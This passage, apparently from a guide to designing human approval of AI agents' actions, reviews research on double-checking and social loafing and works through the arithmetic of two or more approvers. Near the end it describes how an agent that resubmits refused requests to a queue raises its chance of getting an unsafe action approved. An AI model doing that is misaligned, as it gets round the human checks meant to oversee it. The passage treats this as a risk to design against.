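A queue that assigns requests automatically should consider workload only among people who can judge the action. In another Meta experiment, with 28,000 programmers, the software moved less busy people up its list of five suggested reviewers. The share of changes for which programmers chose the top suggestion fell from 30% to 20%, because they skipped people who were free but unsuitable. Nobody would make that correction if the queue assigned the reviewer automatically.

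#### Checking after someone else

Two approvers often work one after the other, and the second may see that the first has approved. Cymek (2024) tested this arrangement in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, using images resembling breast X-rays. Participants looked for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of 320 images. They worked alone, as the first inspector or as the second.

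In the first experiment, with 60 people, second inspectors didn't see the first inspectors' results, and nobody put in noticeably less effort. Pairs together found 71% of the letters, compared with 40% for people working alone, but they also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 compared with 1.6.

In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks they believed came from a partner, but Cymek had prepared them. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the images and then stopped, as if the partner had tired. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. In the last quarter, second inspectors found about as many of the unmarked letters as people working alone, and pairs still found almost twice as many as one person.

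These results are encouraging, but the participants had no other tasks. Cymek also summarises earlier experiments in which people did several tasks at once. Second inspectors in those experiments checked much less when they saw a reliable partner's results, although pairs still found more faults than one person. In a study of document checking, people spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable colleague had read the document, but not after a less reliable one. Approvers usually fit requests around other work, so these studies may be closer to how approval works in a company.

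A machine can have the same effect as a reliable colleague. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked people to find defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had inspected them. *“Social Loafing” in Human-Robot Teams* (Talking Logistics, 2023) reports that, on the same five occasions, people working with the robot found 3.3 defects on average and people working alone found 4.2. If an AI reviewer screens requests before a person sees them, a label such as "passed automated review" might make that person less attentive.

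#### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals have long required two people to check certain medicines, but what they call a double check varies. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, recommends calling a check independent only if the first nurse shares no results or expectations with the second, who verifies every detail against the original order. In a *primed* check, the second nurse already knows the first one's answer. A double signature may include the name of a nurse who did not really check the medicine.

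Most studies don't separate these practices, so it's hard to tell whether double-checking works. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites an earlier systematic review that found not enough evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. In the paper's own data, double-checking was associated with a 30% lower risk of omitted doses.

Staff may also skip most of the check. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a hospital simulation in which participants completed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list. Fewer than half checked the dose, the item they checked most often.

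Checking less often may help people take each check seriously. *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey, found that double-checking the preparation of only high-risk drugs detected errors more effectively than double-checking every drug. The hospitals chose their own policies, so other differences between them may explain the result. The finding is still a reason to be careful about requiring a second approver for every action an agent proposes.

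### The arithmetic of two approvers

Suppose both approvers have to say yes. An unsafe action then goes ahead only if both miss the problem, but a benign action also fails if either of them refuses it. With the short approval screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, individuals approved 55.0% of unsafe actions and 91.7% of benign ones. If one approver's decision tells us nothing about the other's, the rates for two are:

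- **unsafe actions:** 0.550 × 0.550 ≈ 0.30, or 30%;
- **benign actions:** 0.917 × 0.917 ≈ 0.84, or 84%.

The table compares this with giving one person better information, namely the user's original authorisation and the agent's log.

| Arrangement | Unsafe actions approved | Benign actions approved | Approximate reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
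| Two people, short description | 30% | 84% | 33 s |
| One person, authorisation and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| Two people, authorisation and log | 11% | 77% | 77 s |

This comparison is only an illustration, because the researchers tested individuals and the rows for two people are calculations that assume both always read the request. The difference between 30% and 32.5% is far too small to be meaningful with 20 people per screen. But the table suggests that a company with a poor approval screen could get most of the benefit of a second approver by improving the screen. The company would also refuse fewer legitimate actions and interrupt only one person.

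#### When both make the same mistake

Two approvers can make the same mistakes without speaking to each other. Suppose half of all unsafe merges combine the wrong customers and the other half damage billing. A salesperson approves 20% of the first kind and 90% of the second, or 55% overall. Two salespeople with the same knowledge would both approve 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the merges that combine the wrong customers and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of those that damage billing. Together, they would approve 42.5% of all unsafe merges, more than the 30% expected from multiplying the overall rate by itself (0.55 × 0.55).

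More generally, if each person approves a share p of unsafe actions and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their decisions, the share that both approve is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

At ρ = 0, this gives the 30% from the table. At ρ = 1, the second person always agrees with the first, and the rate returns to 55%. A correlation of only 0.09 raises the rate from 30% to 32.5%, the same as for one better-informed reviewer. The correlation between real approvers could easily be higher, because they often read the same screen. If that screen leaves out the billing software, or wrongly describes the agent's file as a summary, it misleads both.

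#### When each relies on the other

A second approver helps even less if they rely on the first. If they accept half of the first approver's approvals without looking and judge the rest normally, the pair approves 0.55 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55) ≈ 43% of unsafe actions.

Both approvers may also become less careful. Alone, each catches 45% of unsafe actions. If each caught a quarter fewer, as in Cymek's 2018 experiment, they would each catch about 34% and approve 66%, so the pair would approve 0.66 × 0.66 ≈ 44%. If each approved 74%, the pair would approve 55%, the same as one approver working alone, and the company would have paid for a second approver without stopping any more unsafe actions.

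### Asking each person a different question

Two people who know different things can do better than two similar people working independently. Suppose someone from finance reviews the merges instead of the second salesperson. The finance reviewer has the opposite strengths and approves 90% of merges involving the wrong customers but only 20% of those that damage billing.

| Approvers | Wrong customers: approved | Billing damage: approved | All unsafe merges: approved |
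|---|---|---|---|
| Two salespeople | 4% | 81% | 42.5% |
| A salesperson and finance | 18% | 18% | 18% |

Each approver alone would still let through 55% of unsafe merges. Together they let through fewer because each catches most of what the other misses. These rates are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever approvers tend to miss different unsafe merges.

The company should therefore ask each person about what they are best placed to judge. It might ask the salesperson, "Are these the customers you wanted to combine?" and finance, "Do you accept the changes to these billing records?" Only finance's answer could count as an independent approval.

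Asking each approver a different question may also reduce social loafing. Cymek notes that people are more likely to loaf when their contributions duplicate someone else's and can't be evaluated individually. If only finance answers the billing question, finance can't assume that the salesperson has dealt with it, and the log records who answered what.

The drawback is that only one person answers each question. If finance approves without looking, the salesperson probably won't notice the damage to billing. For an especially serious risk, the company could have two people in finance answer the billing question without seeing each other's answers.

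### Refusals, order and delay

"At least two approvals" can mean very different things depending on what happens after a refusal. If the company asks two people and either can stop the action, each has a veto. But if it asks three people and any two approvals are enough, one refusal doesn't stop anything. With three independent approvers who each approve 55% of unsafe actions, at least two would approve

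3 × 0.55² × 0.45 + 0.55³ ≈ 57%.

When one approval from a queue is enough, an agent that can resubmit refused requests has a better chance of getting an unsafe action approved. Suppose each member independently has a 45% chance of refusing the action, and a second member reviews it after a refusal without knowing about that refusal. The overall chance that at least one of them approves it is then 1 − 0.45² ≈ 80%. The software should therefore show earlier refusals and let the agent resubmit a request only with a relevant change or new information.

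Vetoes can also block benign actions. If five independent approvers each accept 91.7% of benign actions, only about 65% would get through all five. A company can limit unnecessary refusals by restricting each approver's veto to a specific question. Finance could stop the merge because of unpaid invoices, but not because it disagrees with how sales spends its time.

The order of the approvals affects both delay and independence. It usually makes sense to ask the requester first, since a refusal saves everyone else the work. The database owner and finance can then review the merge at the same time, because neither needs to see the other's decision before making their own. If the three approvals take five minutes, three hours and 20 hours respectively, the whole process takes about 20 hours, compared with about 23 if they are asked one after another.

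Sometimes one approver needs information from another. Finance may be unable to decide until the database owner works out which billing fields the merge would change. The software can give finance the list of fields without showing whether the database owner approved. If finance removes 40 records from the batch, the salesperson and database owner have to confirm the new version.

Each additional approver is also another person who might not answer in time. If three people each have a 90% chance of responding the same day, independently of one another, all three will respond that day only about 73% of the time. Reminders help, and Frontegg can send them automatically. A company can also name a deputy for each question, so that someone else in finance can answer when the usual approver is away. If it lets any available person answer instead, the merge may go ahead without anyone from finance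 looking at the billing records.
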